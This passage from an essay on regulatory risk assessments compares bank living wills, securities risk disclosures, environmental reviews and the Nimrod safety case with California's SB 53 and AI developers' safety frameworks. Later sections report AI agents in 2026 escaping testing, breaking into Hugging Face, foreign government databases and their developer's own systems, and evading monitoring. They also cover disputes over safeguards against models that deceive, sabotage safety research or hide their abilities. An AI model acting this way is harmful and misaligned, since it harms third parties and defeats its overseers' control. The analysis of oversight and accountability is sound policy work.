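The Act also forbids private lawsuits based on a plan. Shareholders therefore cannot sue a bank for admitting in its plan that one of its subsidiaries would run out of cash within a week.

In August 2014 the FDIC found that the plans of 11 large banks were not credible. The banks had assumed, without much support, that customers, trading partners and foreign regulators would behave helpfully in a crisis. Thomas Hoenig, the FDIC's vice chairman, wrote that the plans' thousands of pages offered "no credible or clear path through bankruptcy". The Federal Reserve also told the banks to improve their plans but did not join the finding. The agencies can penalize a bank only if both make that finding, so no bank was yet at risk of a penalty.

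The agencies first agreed in April 2016, when they jointly rejected the plans of five of the eight largest American banks: Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, JPMorgan Chase, State Street and Wells Fargo. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley each failed with only one agency, and so avoided a joint finding. Only Citigroup satisfied both, though they told it to improve its plan. The first five had until 1 October to fix theirs.

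Four banks corrected the deficiencies in their plans, but Wells Fargo corrected only one of its three. In December 2016 the agencies barred it from setting up new international banking entities or acquiring any nonbank subsidiary. They also threatened to freeze the size of its nonbank and brokerage businesses if it did not fix the rest by the end of March 2017. Wells Fargo revised its plan again, and the agencies lifted the restrictions in April.

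The banks changed their businesses as well as their documents. They placed cash where a failing subsidiary could reach it, closed or merged legal entities, and rewrote internal contracts so services such as computing would continue during a bankruptcy. JPMorgan Chase set up an intermediate holding company in 2016 to support troubled subsidiaries. Large banks also amended their derivatives contracts so trading partners could not all cancel at once, as many had done with Lehman.

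Regulators were tightening other rules for the same banks at the time, so the improvement can't all be due to living wills. Nicola Cetorelli and James Traina tried to isolate the effect of living wills in *Resolving "Too Big to Fail"* (2018), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper. They compared the funding costs of banks subject to the duty with those of a weighted mix of similar firms. The duty appeared to raise a bank's cost of capital by 0.22 percentage points a year, about a tenth of its total funding costs. They interpret this as investors charging more because they were less sure of a bailout. The figure may still include some effects of the other rules.

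In the earlier inequality, Dodd-Frank raises both *p*, the chance that a bad report leads to a penalty, and *F*, the penalty. Officials read every plan, and a limit on growth, unlike a fixed fine, costs a large bank more than a small one. The weakness is that two agencies must agree before the formal process that leads to penalties can begin. In June 2024 the FDIC found Citigroup's plan not credible because of doubts about how the bank would unwind its derivatives. The Federal Reserve considered the same problem less serious, so Citigroup again avoided that process.

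Dodd-Frank did not require a living will from any of the three large American banks that failed in the spring of 2023. Silicon Valley Bank, with $209 billion in assets, fell below the Act's general threshold, which Congress had raised from $50 billion to $250 billion in 2018. The Act covers holding companies, and Signature Bank and First Republic did not have one. Silicon Valley Bank had filed its first plan in December 2022 under a separate FDIC rule, which lacks the Act's penalties. Three months later, its customers withdrew $42 billion in one day. The government protected every depositor at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature, including those with balances far above the insurance limit, because it feared that the panic would spread.

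These failures mostly reveal a gap in the trigger. Credit Suisse, which collapsed the same month, is a harder case for defenders of living wills. It was one of the 11 banks from 2014, and the Swiss authorities had prepared a plan for winding it down. Instead of using it, the Swiss government arranged a takeover by UBS and guaranteed up to 9 billion francs of losses. The Financial Stability Board, an international body, later concluded that the authorities could have carried out the plan. Regulators can force a bank to keep improving its plan, but they can't find out in advance whether officials will dare to use it. In that respect, even a good living will resembles the "fantasy documents" that Clarke described.

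### Warnings in securities filings

Securities law mainly works through *B*, the value of a good report to its author. Since 2005 the Securities and Exchange Commission has required most public companies to list their main risks in their annual reports. A 1995 law had already given companies a reason to do this well. If a forecast turns out wrong, the company can often defeat a lawsuit by showing that it gave "meaningful cautionary statements" with the forecast. A drug company that predicts $500 million in sales gains some protection by warning that a particular trial could fail, but little by warning that results may vary.

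The same law also protects companies even if they gave no specific warning, because investors who sue over a forecast must prove that the company actually knew it was false. In *Slayton v. American Express* (2010), a federal appeals court thought the company's warning about its risky bonds was close to boilerplate, partly because the wording had stayed the same while the problem grew. American Express still won, because the investors had not adequately alleged that it knew its forecast was wrong. A company can therefore benefit from not investigating a risk too closely, as it can under SB 53's exemption for statements made in good faith.

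A warning that something "may" happen protects a company less once it has happened. In 2021 another appeals court let investors sue Alphabet, Google's parent company, which had left its general security warnings unchanged after finding a flaw that exposed users' data.

*The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures* (2016), by Ole-Kristian Hope, Danqi Hu and Hai Lu, measures how specific these warnings are. It uses software to count the names of people, places and organizations, along with dates, percentages and sums of money, and divides the total by the number of words. "We may face strong competition" scores zero. "Our Reno plant made 40% of our products in 2025" scores 0.3, because three of its ten words are counted. Share prices reacted more strongly to annual reports with more specific risk sections, and analysts assessed those companies' risks better. However, the measure counts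 any detail, useful or not, including the name in BP's oil spill plan of a turtle expert who had died.

Other studies find that companies' risk disclosures are informative. John Campbell and colleagues (2014) found that companies facing greater risks disclosed more of them, and that the kinds of risk disclosed matched the companies' circumstances. Todd Kravet and Volkan Muslu (2013) found that share prices became more volatile after companies expanded their risk disclosures. The link was weaker where a company's disclosures departed from those of its industry, which Kravet and Muslu saw as some support for critics who consider company-level warnings boilerplate.

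In *Carrot or Stick?* (2016), Karen Nelson and Adam Pritchard examined the threat of lawsuits more directly, over the years before and after the 2005 mandate. While risk sections were voluntary, companies more likely to be sued listed more risks, revised their wording more from year to year and wrote more readably. After the mandate, the other companies caught up on these measures. But the disclosures of companies more likely to be sued were significantly more informative about actual risk only while disclosure was voluntary. This is consistent with the idea that a mandate spreads the form of a good report further than its content, though other things also changed in those years.

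Investors may be slow to notice changes in a company's reports. In *Lazy Prices* (2020), Lauren Cohen, Christopher Malloy and Quoc Nguyen compared each company's reports with its earlier ones. Shares in companies that changed their wording tended to earn lower returns over the following months, and changes to the risk section were especially informative. Prices hardly moved when the reports came out, and investors took months to act on the information.

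In its amended share-offering document of November 2026, Anthropic states that it has met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The disclosure shows how securities law can add liability to an AI safety policy. The 1995 protection for forecasts excludes initial public offerings, and a company that sells shares this way is liable for a material misstatement or omission in its offering document even if it did not intend to mislead. If an offering raised $50 billion and the shares then lost a tenth of their value because of an undisclosed fact, investors could claim up to $5 billion, which is 5,000 times SB 53's maximum fine. Liability may not explain Anthropic's disclosure, since METR had just published its own estimate and silence would have looked strange. Securities law also protects investors, so it covers a danger to the public only if that danger could affect the share price.

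### The Midas Project's allegations against OpenAI

SB 53 has no equivalent of the FDIC to read frameworks and reject inadequate ones. The Midas Project, the watchdog group Gallagher writes for, has tried to do part of that job by comparing OpenAI's published promises with its model releases. It has twice accused the company of breaking the law, which OpenAI denies.

The first accusation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as High for hacking ability (*GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, 2026). According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the Midas Project argued that this rating meant OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also required safeguards against misbehavior by the model itself, such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.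 The group said that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place.

OpenAI replied that a High rating alone was not enough to require these safeguards. In a note in the system card, it wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High hacking ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It did not believe GPT-5.3-Codex had that autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that supported SB 53, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

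OpenAI monitored its staff's use of the model, but checked the model's actions only after the fact. The company acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards for internal use. If the Midas Project's reading was correct, OpenAI would have had trouble showing that it had complied.

Even on OpenAI's reading, someone had to decide whether the model could work independently for long periods. OpenAI had no robust test for this, so it relied on substitute tests and the judgment of its own experts. The system card contains evidence on both sides:

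- The US government's AI testing center saw the model make progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours of work.
- OpenAI itself wrote that the model's results on simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".
- Irregular, a security firm, found that the model could not solve any of the challenges in a test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks.

OpenAI responded to missing evidence with more caution about hacking than about autonomy. It could not rule out High hacking ability, so it treated the model as High. It could not reliably measure autonomy either, but it treated the model as below the threshold. It may have had good reasons for the difference, since the results of the hacking tests had at least crossed its warning levels.

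A court would first have to decide what the framework meant. Judges often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, and they could do the same here because OpenAI wrote the framework. OpenAI could answer that courts hesitate to impose penalties under an unclear rule. OpenAI explained the framework's meaning in the report on the model in dispute, instead of amending the framework before the release, and promised to make future versions more explicit. It may well have meant this all along, but if such an explanation settles what a promise means, a company can narrow any promise once it becomes inconvenient.

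In May 2026 OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework, the document it wrote for legal purposes. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, OpenAI promises in the framework to assess each new model for four kinds of risk: hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. For each risk, it promises to place the model in one of three tiers, each with its own safeguards.

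In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra, and none of the reports on these models mentioned the tiers. OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident" in its compliance and that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

Readers probably lost little from the missing tier for hacking, because OpenAI did rate Astra Critical under the Preparedness Framework. But the Midas Project points out that the framework doesn't assess loss of control, so nothing replaced the missing tier for that risk. OpenAI released Astra less than two months after the break-in at Hugging Face.

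OpenAI may have assigned a tier without reporting it in the system card. That would answer the charge that it skipped the assessment but raise another problem, because SB 53 requires a public summary of catastrophic-risk assessments. The Attorney General could find out whether OpenAI assigned a tier by asking for the documents. In February, a representative told Nolan that the office was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation.

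### Why a developer may gain by promising less

Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, says SB 53 requires developers to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. As Johnston says, that makes a violation embarrassing. It also gives developers a reason to choose an undemanding plan.

The group could make both accusations because OpenAI had written that a certain rating calls for certain safeguards and that every new model gets a tier. These promises were specific enough to compare with what OpenAI did. It would be much harder for an outsider to show that xAI had broken its word, because xAI said only that it "may" shut a system down. Accusations of broken promises are therefore a poor guide to which company is most careless, since they fall mostly on companies that make specific promises.

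Suppose a developer has a 2% chance each year of accidentally breaking each specific promise it makes, and these accidents are independent. With 20 promises, the chance of breaking at least one in a year is 1 − 0.98<sup>20</sup>, or about 33%. With five promises, it is about 10%. Deleting 15 promises would therefore cut the developer's risk by more than two-thirds without making any model safer. SB 53's fine is small for such a company, but a breach also brings bad publicity and gives opponents evidence for other lawsuits.

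Banks also write their own plans, and companies write their own risk factors, but vagueness serves them less well.

| | If the text is vague | If the text is specific but turns out wrong, or the author breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Living will | Regulators can reject it and then restrict the bank | Nobody can bring a private suit based on the plan |
| Risk factors in a securities filing | The company may lose one of its defenses | The warning still helps, unless it hid something the company knew |
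| SB 53 framework | It probably complies if it covers the required topics | The state can seek up to $1 million per violation |

A developer still has some reasons to be specific. Customers and staff may want firm promises, and the developer may use its framework to run its own operations. The European Commission can question a weak framework under the AI Act. OpenAI wrote three tiers for each of four risks after SB 53 took effect, so legal exposure does not always produce vague text. Those risks match the four that the EU Code requires every signatory to study, which suggests that the Code, rather than SB 53, made this part of the framework more specific.

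A rule that binds all developers would reduce the disadvantage of promising more than competitors do. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to adopt such a rule by strengthening SB 53, the state's AI law. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) calls OpenAI the first major AI laboratory to seek changes to the law, which the company had earlier opposed. OpenAI wanted the law to cover models still in training or testing. According to Fortune (2026), developers would have to monitor these models for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems, and meet stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

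OpenAI's proposal would turn a voluntary practice into a duty, but it defines incidents narrowly. It would cover conduct that could get past "a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. It would not cover an agent that seized control of its own developer's computers, as California later alleged OpenAI's agents had done, though the cybersecurity requirements might help to prevent this.

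### California's suit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. The suit claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance by letting its agents do things like break into Hugging Face, and that it violated the state's Unfair Competition Law (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

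The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* does not include a claim under SB 53. Its caption cites only the Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code on nuisance. SB 53 is in a different part of the Business and Professions Code from the Unfair Competition Law, and the complaint's introduction does not mention it. The state could still use SB 53 indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law lets a plaintiff rely on violations of other statutes.

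California Attorney General Bonta's central allegation is that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without enough safeguards and misled the public about it. OpenAI had assured people that it tested its models in secure environments and watched them closely. Bonta alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. The state also alleges that OpenAI's agents broke into foreign government databases holding health information and gained administrator-level access to critical systems at OpenAI itself.

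The state also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and kept testing despite evidence that its security was insufficient. The introduction does not identify the policies. Breaking a promise in the published framework could violate SB 53, but the law may not cover unpublished rules for staff.

Bonta also accuses OpenAI of withholding information. According to the complaint, OpenAI recently admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The state also says the company responded to subpoenas with public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). A court has not yet tested these allegations.

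Drew Pusateri, a spokesperson for OpenAI, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. That point has some force, since Constantin reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI, but it is a better reason to investigate them too than to excuse OpenAI. Pusateri also said that OpenAI takes misalignment seriously and has dealt constructively with the Attorney General's office, though the second claim is hard to reconcile with the state's account of the subpoenas.

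Under the older laws, unlike SB 53, the state does not have to show that a model exceeded a computing threshold, or that an incident met a narrow definition of catastrophic risk. The potential penalties are also larger. The Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 per violation, and courts can count each misleading communication separately. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 for each of some 240,000 violations. The state doesn't need to prove anyone's losses, because it is seeking civil penalties. (Barmann calls the money "damages", but the caption lists penalties.) A judge can also order the company to stop a nuisance and pay to undo it. Three companies paid $305 million in 2019 to settle a California nuisance case over lead paint.

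The two claims would give developers different incentives if they succeeded. The deception claim depends on what OpenAI told the public, so its success could lead other companies to describe their safeguards more briefly and vaguely. The nuisance claim depends mainly on what OpenAI's agents did and how the company ran its tests, so a developer that had promised nothing could be just as liable.

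## Whether assessments change decisions

Fines and lawsuits can push a company or an agency to write a better report, but the report prevents harm only if somebody acts on it. To measure a report's effect on a decision, a researcher would have to compare the actual decision with the one the same people would have made without the report, which nobody can observe.

### Plans that nobody publishes

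If a staff biologist persuades a highway agency to drop a route through a marsh before the agency publishes anything, the environmental impact statement (EIS) will compare only the remaining routes. An outsider who compares the statement with the finished road will conclude that the assessment changed nothing.

In *The Effect of NEPA Outside the Courtroom* (2009), the law professor Michael Gerrard argues that lawsuits are a poor measure of the Act's influence because much of it comes earlier, while agencies are still shaping their projects. Serge Taylor's study of specialists inside the Army Corps of Engineers and the Forest Service supports this. But the claim is hard to test, because a shelved plan has no EIS and the people who remember it often have a stake in the answer. Specialists want to have made a difference, and managers may prefer to say the project was sound from the start.

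The best evidence comes from cases where records show what the agency intended before the assessment. When the Energy Department drafted an EIS for Los Alamos, its nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, commenters warned about wildfire. The department added a wildfire analysis to the final version in 1999 and cleared trees and brush around some buildings that held radioactive material. In May 2000 a wildfire burned thousands of acres of laboratory land, and those buildings survived.

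Sometimes the delay caused by preparing an environmental impact statement (EIS) matters more than what the statement contains. Around 1990 the Energy Department was under pressure to choose a design for a new reactor to make tritium for nuclear weapons. While it was still working on the EIS, the Cold War ended and the country needed far less tritium. In 1992 Energy Secretary James Watkins told a House committee "thank God for NEPA", because the department might otherwise have committed itself to the wrong technology. Although the EIS had not predicted the end of the Cold War, preparing it had delayed the choice until the department knew the war was over.

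Good evidence also shows agencies deciding first and studying afterward. In 1997, the Council on Environmental Quality reviewed NEPA's first 25 years and found that the Act had made agencies take the environment more seriously, but that they sometimes consulted others only after they had effectively made the decision.

In 1996, for example, a federal agency signed an agreement to help the Makah, a tribe in Washington State, obtain a quota for hunting gray whales. It wrote its environmental assessment the following year and found no significant impact. In *Metcalf v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court ruled that the assessment had come too late to be objective and ordered a new one. The new assessment reached the same conclusion, and another court ruling then required a full environmental impact statement. In 2024 the agency approved a hunt of up to 25 whales over ten years, compared with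 the original quota of 20 over five. After more than two decades of litigation and study, the agency still approved the hunt but allowed over a third fewer whales per year, a reduction that the study may have caused.

Stephen Jay and three British colleagues reviewed research on environmental assessment in 2007 and concluded that assessments had relatively limited influence on decisions. Their conclusion fits these cases. Assessments seem to change a project's details, and sometimes its timing, more often than they stop it.

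### Whether economic analysis improved rules

The same pattern appears in regulation. Hahn and Tetlock (2008), in *Has Economic Analysis Improved Regulatory Decisions?*, reviewed the research on US rules and found little evidence that economic analysis had a large overall effect, though they could not rule one out.

Their best example of an analysis changing a decision is lead in gasoline. The Reagan administration took office in 1981 intending to eliminate the limit on it. Analysts then estimated that a stricter limit would cost refiners less than $2 billion over four years, while the reduction in adults' blood pressure alone would be worth more than $18 billion. The administration tightened the limit instead. Because its original intention was public, the reversal is unusually strong evidence that the analysis mattered.

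Typical cases are less dramatic. In Richard Morgenstern's 1997 book, economists who had worked on 12 environmental rules all reported that analysis had improved the rules, reducing costs in all 12 cases and increasing benefits in five. Hahn and Tetlock point out that these economists were judging their own work. Some of the economists also said that the analysis helped settle details, such as how strict a limit should be, but did not change how the agency defined the problem.

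Scott Farrow used statistics rather than people's recollections to test whether White House review screened out inefficient rules. He compared the cost per life saved of 69 rules proposed between 1967 and 1991. If review had screened out inefficient rules, the rejected ones should have cost much more per life saved than the accepted ones. They cost only slightly more, and the final rules were no more efficient than the proposals.

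Review could still have deterred agencies from proposing their worst ideas, which would not appear in a list of proposals. If so, proposals should have become more efficient over time, but Farrow found no sign of that either. The test isn't conclusive, because agencies may have adopted the cheapest ways of saving lives first. The remaining options would then have cost more, which could have offset any gain from deterrence.

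Hahn and Tetlock nevertheless support more analysis because it costs so little. They estimate that analyzing and reviewing a major rule costs about $720,000, or $72 million a year for 100 rules. The government had priced substantial costs and benefits for 95 major rules from 1995 to 2005, and by its own estimates, 14 of them probably cost more than they were worth. Stopping those 14 would have saved about $250 million a year. But agencies had already analyzed these rules and issued them anyway. The public would gain that $250 million if agencies obeyed the analysis, but more analysis would not necessarily produce the gain.

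Congress has also tried adding requirements, such as those in the Unfunded Mandates Reform Act of 1995, but according to the Cato Institute, they appear to have had little effect.

### A duty to reduce the harm

Another approach is to limit what an assessment's author may do with the findings. The Supreme Court held in *Robertson* that NEPA does not require an agency to adopt any of the protective measures its EIS discusses. *Let's Bring a Bit of Substance to NEPA* (Haugrud 2009) proposed making such measures mandatory. Haugrud headed a US Justice Department section that handles natural resources cases, but wrote in a personal capacity.

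California has had a rule of this kind since the 1970s. Under the California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA), a state or local agency may not approve a project with significant environmental effects if a feasible alternative or protective measure would substantially reduce them. Feasibility depends partly on cost and technology. If serious harm remains after the agency has required everything feasible, it can still approve the project, but it must explain in writing, with supporting evidence, which benefits outweigh the harm.

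| | NEPA | CEQA | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the author consider ways to reduce harm? | Yes | Yes | It must describe its approach to them |
| Must it adopt them? | No | Yes, if they are feasible and the harm is significant | Only if its own framework commits it to |
| Can it go ahead if serious harm remains? | Yes | Yes, with a written justification | Yes, unless its own framework forbids it |
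| Who checks that the measures happen? | The Act names nobody | The agency, under a monitoring or reporting program | The company, through its internal governance |

For example, if noise from a planned highway in California will disturb a school, and a noise wall is affordable and would work, the agency has to require the wall. Under NEPA, the agency could describe the wall accurately and still not require it.

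The monitoring duty in the bottom row dates from 1989, almost two decades after the Act itself, and evidence on how well it works is thin. The best comparison comes from a different law. A team led by Richard Ambrose of UCLA checked wetlands that builders in California had promised to create or restore in return for permits issued between 1991 and 2002. Builders did what their permits required two-thirds to three-quarters of the time, but the wetlands were seldom in the best condition, even when the builder had complied. For example, a builder can plant all 500 willows that a permit requires on ground too dry to be a wetland. For a mitigation duty to succeed, someone has to check whether the required work achieved its purpose, as well as whether it was done.

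Giving a legal duty more force also gives people more reason to misuse it, as happened with CEQA. Because CEQA limits decisions and lets outsiders sue, neighbors have often used it to delay housing they disliked for reasons unrelated to the environment. In June 2025 California exempted most new housing on urban sites from the law.

No California law gives AI developers a comparable duty. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, notes that frontier models do not have to meet any substantive standard before release. In September 2026, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop recommendations on several stronger measures, including emergency shutdown mechanisms and auditors stationed inside companies. A rule modeled on CEQA would be less prescriptive than these measures. It would require a developer that found a serious risk to adopt any feasible safeguard or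 show why none was feasible. A developer would find it hard to argue that a safeguard was infeasible if a competitor already used it.

### The Nimrod safety case

A substantive duty can also fail if nobody takes the assessment seriously. On 2 September 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refueling in the air and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had most likely overflowed during the refueling and reached a hot pipe.

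Since 2002, British regulations had required a "safety case" for military aircraft, a document that identifies the hazards that could destroy the aircraft and shows how its operators control them. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did most of the work on the Nimrod's safety case, and a team at the Ministry of Defence completed it. QinetiQ, a defense technology company, was the independent adviser. According to Pennington's *Normalisation of Deviance*, the work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000.

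The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, to investigate. *The Nimrod Review* (2009) called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that a competent one would have prevented the accident. The fire risk was actually on the list of hazards, as number H73. The review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes how it got past three organizations:

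- **BAE Systems** left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". H73 was both. At the handover meetings the company gave the impression that it had finished the job, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained.
- **The Ministry's team** had put a fairly junior person in charge. It did not read the company's reports carefully, signed off the work, and later classed H73 as "tolerable".
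- **QinetiQ** signed off without having read any of the reports.

The Nimrod assessment had an outside reviewer, a named author and a specific list of hazards, but it failed because each organization relied on the others. They also all assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years. When everyone already believes the conclusion, checking the evidence seems like paperwork, and the review found that the safety case had become a box-ticking exercise.

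The review criticized ten people by role: eight in the three organizations and two senior officers who had run the Ministry's logistics organization during a period of deep cuts. The logistics organization had been told to cut its costs by 20% in five years, and the review found that financial targets had drawn attention away from airworthiness. The review named individuals but did not blame the accident on them alone.

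In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) adds that the engineers and crews at the Nimrod's home base took no part in writing the safety case, and that very few of them knew it existed. They were the most likely to know where the aircraft leaked. He also complains that consultants padded such documents to justify their invoices and to give the documents a "thud factor".

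The review recommended renaming the documents "risk cases", so that authors would look for reasons an aircraft might be unsafe instead of arguing that it was safe. It also recommended that the armed forces write them in-house, keep them short, and give crews and maintenance staff a major role. It called for an independent authority over military airworthiness, and in December 2009 the defense secretary announced that the government would create one, according to UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009).

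Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable when people use them properly, though few researchers have tested whether they make equipment safer. An in-house author is also less independent of the people who want the aircraft to fly. OpenAI hopes eventually to justify training runs with safety cases. In AI, the equivalent of the Nimrod's crews would be the engineers who watch the models work every day.

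### Checking afterward

An agency that never checks how its rules turned out cannot learn which of its forecasts were wrong. Such checks are rare for US rules. Lutter (2013), in *Regulatory policy*, searched for economic studies that showed whether past federal rules had been worthwhile, and found suitable studies for only five rules, all from the agency that regulates vehicle safety. Hahn and Tetlock blame the scarcity on missing data, lack of money and agencies' lack of interest. They also warn that the few existing checks may not be representative, because academics tend to study rules likely to give a publishable result.

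After an accident, investigators depend on the evidence that survives. At the Nimrod crash site, they had to cut short their work because enemy forces were nearby, and most of the wreckage later disappeared. But they had taken photographs and recovered the aircraft's recording equipment, and these were enough to establish the probable cause. The equipment was on board because someone had decided that investigators might need it.

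The new AI laws in California, New York and Illinois require developers to report incidents but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep (LaRoche, *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, Lawfare, September 2026). California's SB 53 does require companies to keep the unredacted text of their published documents for five years. That text would show what a company had promised, but would be little help in reconstructing what a model did during an incident.

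An investigator would want the exact version of the model, its instructions, a log of every command it ran, its written reasoning, and any alarms, with the names of the people who saw them. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI has deactivated an unreleased model that played a key role in the break-in at Hugging Face. Deactivating a model is a sensible precaution and does not mean deleting it. If OpenAI had deleted the model, nobody could have rerun it to find out whether it would do the same thing again. The three states' AI laws would not have forbidden the deletion. Ordinary legal rules forbid companies to destroy evidence once they expect a lawsuit, but most incidents never lead to one.

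Storing the logs would cost money, and they could contain customers' private data, so a law would need to limit how long developers can keep them and who can see them. Airlines deal with a similar problem by recording over old cockpit audio unless something goes wrong. An AI developer could delete routine logs after some months and keep everything connected with an incident.

A company can also tell a regulator more than state law requires. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the EU's AI Office, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. However, the quality of a report depends on the records behind it, which the developer chooses.

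### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI slowed its own development in the summer of 2026, which may be the clearest case so far of an AI risk assessment affecting a decision. Its framework promises to halt development of a model with Critical hacking ability, but only until OpenAI has "specified" safeguards and security standards that would be adequate. On a literal reading, the company could meet this condition just by writing the standards down.

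Some critics thought the promise already applied in July. Nathan Calvin of Encode and Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project told Fortune's Nolan (2026) that the models that attacked Hugging Face seemed to meet the definition of Critical. Johnston also saw how OpenAI could dispute this, since the definition requires a model to exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" and it was unclear whether the flaws in this attack qualified. OpenAI did not answer the question directly.

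OpenAI nevertheless paused some work immediately after the break-in. It stopped frontier models in its research systems from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, and decided case by case what could resume. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), on 7 August the company could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, which had taken no part in the attack, and paused only the Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the slowdown as required by the framework.

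On 28 August OpenAI restarted the large training run it had paused. Four days later it confirmed the Critical rating and said Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. It gave some evidence for that judgment. In a test based on the break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack forbidden systems in 56% of attempts when its usual safeguards were off, and Astra never did.

The assessment clearly had an effect, since the finding of 7 August led to wider monitoring of Astra and the strictest security controls. OpenAI also reported "great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not give a total for the cost.

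But the accident seems to have mattered at least as much. OpenAI attributes its two-week training pause to the break-in, and it had paused other work before it had any finding about Astra. Without the break-in, the same test result might have led to a shorter and cheaper response. We cannot know, and nearly all the evidence comes from OpenAI's own posts. The episode was also brief, and OpenAI knew roughly which safeguards it needed to build, so the episode is little evidence of whether the company would stop for a year, or stop with no solution in sight.

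A company may also have commercial reasons to advertise its caution. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, said that requiring such safeguards by law would burden smaller rivals more than OpenAI, but that the safeguards may still be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

### Anthropic's withdrawn promise

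Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models became more powerful than its safety measures could handle. Version 3.0, in February 2026, removed that unilateral commitment.

Anthropic argued mainly that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do leading safety research. Jared Kaplan told *Time* magazine that stopping alone would not help anyone if rivals were racing ahead. Anthropic also argued that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that a single company might be unable to implement some of the strongest safeguards, and that governments had moved more slowly than it had hoped.

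The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also introduced regular risk reports, including those that METR reviewed. Anthropic still expected to delay development under some conditions, but these are narrower than before and depend partly on whether it is ahead of its competitors.

Chris Painter of METR welcomed the reports but worried about losing fixed thresholds. Without them, Painter told *Time*, danger could rise gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. Three months earlier, *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, had identified the legal weakness, warning that a company could discard a commitment "simply by publishing an updated policy".

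Anthropic's competition argument is serious and applies to any promise that binds one company, but it was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. By the time Anthropic made this argument, the models were stronger and it had more to lose by stopping, which is the situation a promise to stop is meant for. Its argument about tests is better, because a company that must halt after a bad result has a reason to interpret results generously. Removing the requirement to halt may therefore make Anthropic's reports more candid. METR's reviews suggest that this has worked only in part, since the August report still led readers to underestimate how fast AI was speeding up research.

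OpenAI kept its rule and partly followed it, while Anthropic withdrew its own before the rule required it to stop. This does not make OpenAI more reliable, because its promise was easier to keep and by mid-August it was already rewriting the framework that contained the promise.

Once an agency has made a noise wall a condition of a highway's approval under the California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA), the builder cannot remove it by publishing a new noise policy. The agency can drop the wall only if it gives a legitimate reason and supports it with evidence.
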